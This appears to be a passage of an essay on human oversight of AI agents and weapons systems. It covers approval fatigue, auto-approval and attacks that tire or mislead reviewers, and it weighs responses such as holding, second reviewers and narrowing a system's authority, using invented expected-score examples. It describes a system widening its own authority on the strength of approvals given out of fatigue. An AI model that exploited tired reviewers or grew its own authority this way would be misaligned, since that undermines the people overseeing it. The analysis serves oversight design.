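People also cannot judge many requests from what the screen shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A weapons console has the same fault if it displays a label and a confidence score without the picture.

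*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that users have to oversee an agent while trying to get their own work done. Having other tasks also seemed to be why Parasuraman's volunteers missed automation failures.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A system that uses past approvals to decide what to allow in future would count approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust, and would widen its own authority just when its reviewer had stopped paying attention.

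Asking less can therefore be safer. Suppose a machine has 200 doubtful targets in a shift. The operator approves 98% of the correct ones however many requests the machine makes, but lets through 20% of the wrong ones when it asks about 50 targets and 60% when it asks about all 200. Asking about all 200 scores −64, while asking about 50 and holding fire on the rest scores 24. These error rates are invented. *Oversight Has a Capacity* also finds that the safest number of requests is below the maximum, but it relies on modelling, not a study of people. The decline among Anthropic's testers makes the pattern believable.

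An enemy can exploit a system that stops to ask a human. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire human reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. Cheap decoys could similarly tire or mislead a weapons crew.

### Responses to a doubtful operator

The machine has more options than to carry on or stop.

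| Response | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The target will still be there later | Delay can cost lives, and an enemy may provoke it |
| Slow down | The operator is rushed | An inattentive operator only takes longer to approve |
| Second reviewer | Other qualified people are free | Both may rely on the same bad data |
| Handover | The operator is absent or has failed tests | The new operator doesn't know the situation |
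| Narrower authority | Some actions are much less dangerous than others | Someone must define the safe actions beforehand |

If two reviewers like A must both approve a target and their errors are independent, the score rises from 0.28 to 0.68. It stays at 0.28 if the second reviewer just follows the first. Pairing A with B, who is useless as a reviewer, gives 0.26, almost as high as A alone, provided they decide separately. The benefit of a second reviewer disappears if both are looking at the same outdated record, as the reviewers at Minab may have been.

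Handing control to a relief operator in the middle of an engagement is risky because that operator has not seen what happened before they took over. Handing the whole task back to the crew is also risky because crews can lack practice at it, as John Hawley saw in Patriot crews.

Narrowing the system's authority is probably the best first step because it does little harm if the doubt about oversight proves unfounded. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents carry out low-risk actions freely, seek approval for risky ones and never perform certain others. It also recommends ways to undo mistakes. A weapon can't undo a strike, but it can keep tracking a target while its software blocks firing.

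Claude Code's automatic check combines several of these responses. When the check blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. The user then has to judge the hardest cases, but has seen few earlier prompts and so should be less tired of them.

For planned strikes, the system could reasonably block firing at the first failed test, then call in a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first one's answer, and hold if nobody is available. Systems also commonly hold when they lose their link, but after a failed test a person can still explain what went wrong.

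### The cost of holding under attack

So far, holding has scored 0, which is reasonable for a parked truck but not for a missile approaching a warship. Suppose the machine estimates a 90% probability that an object is a missile, and letting a real missile through scores −30. The other values stay the same.

| Choice | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Ask A | −0.3 |
| Act alone | −1.1 |
| Ask B | −3.4 |
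| Hold | −27 |

Holding is now by far the worst choice. Asking A is still the best, unless the delay lets through more than about 3% of the missiles that the gun would otherwise have stopped, in which case acting alone scores better. Carey and Everitt's proof doesn't cover this situation, because it requires that shutting the machine down does no harm on average.

The rule that doubt may only narrow the machine's authority has its greatest disadvantage here, because with B on duty, letting the gun fire by itself scores best. Before the attack, the commander should therefore authorise the gun to engage incoming missiles in a set area for a set time. The authority then comes from a person who had time to think about it, and the gun gains no further authority when its operator fails a test.

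The authorisation should lapse when the attack ends, because a target the machine labels a missile is less likely to be one when real missiles are rare. In this example, firing is better than holding fire when the chance that the target is a missile is above 39%. Over Iraq in 2003, friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles, so the chance that a target labelled a missile by a Patriot really was one may often have been below 39%.
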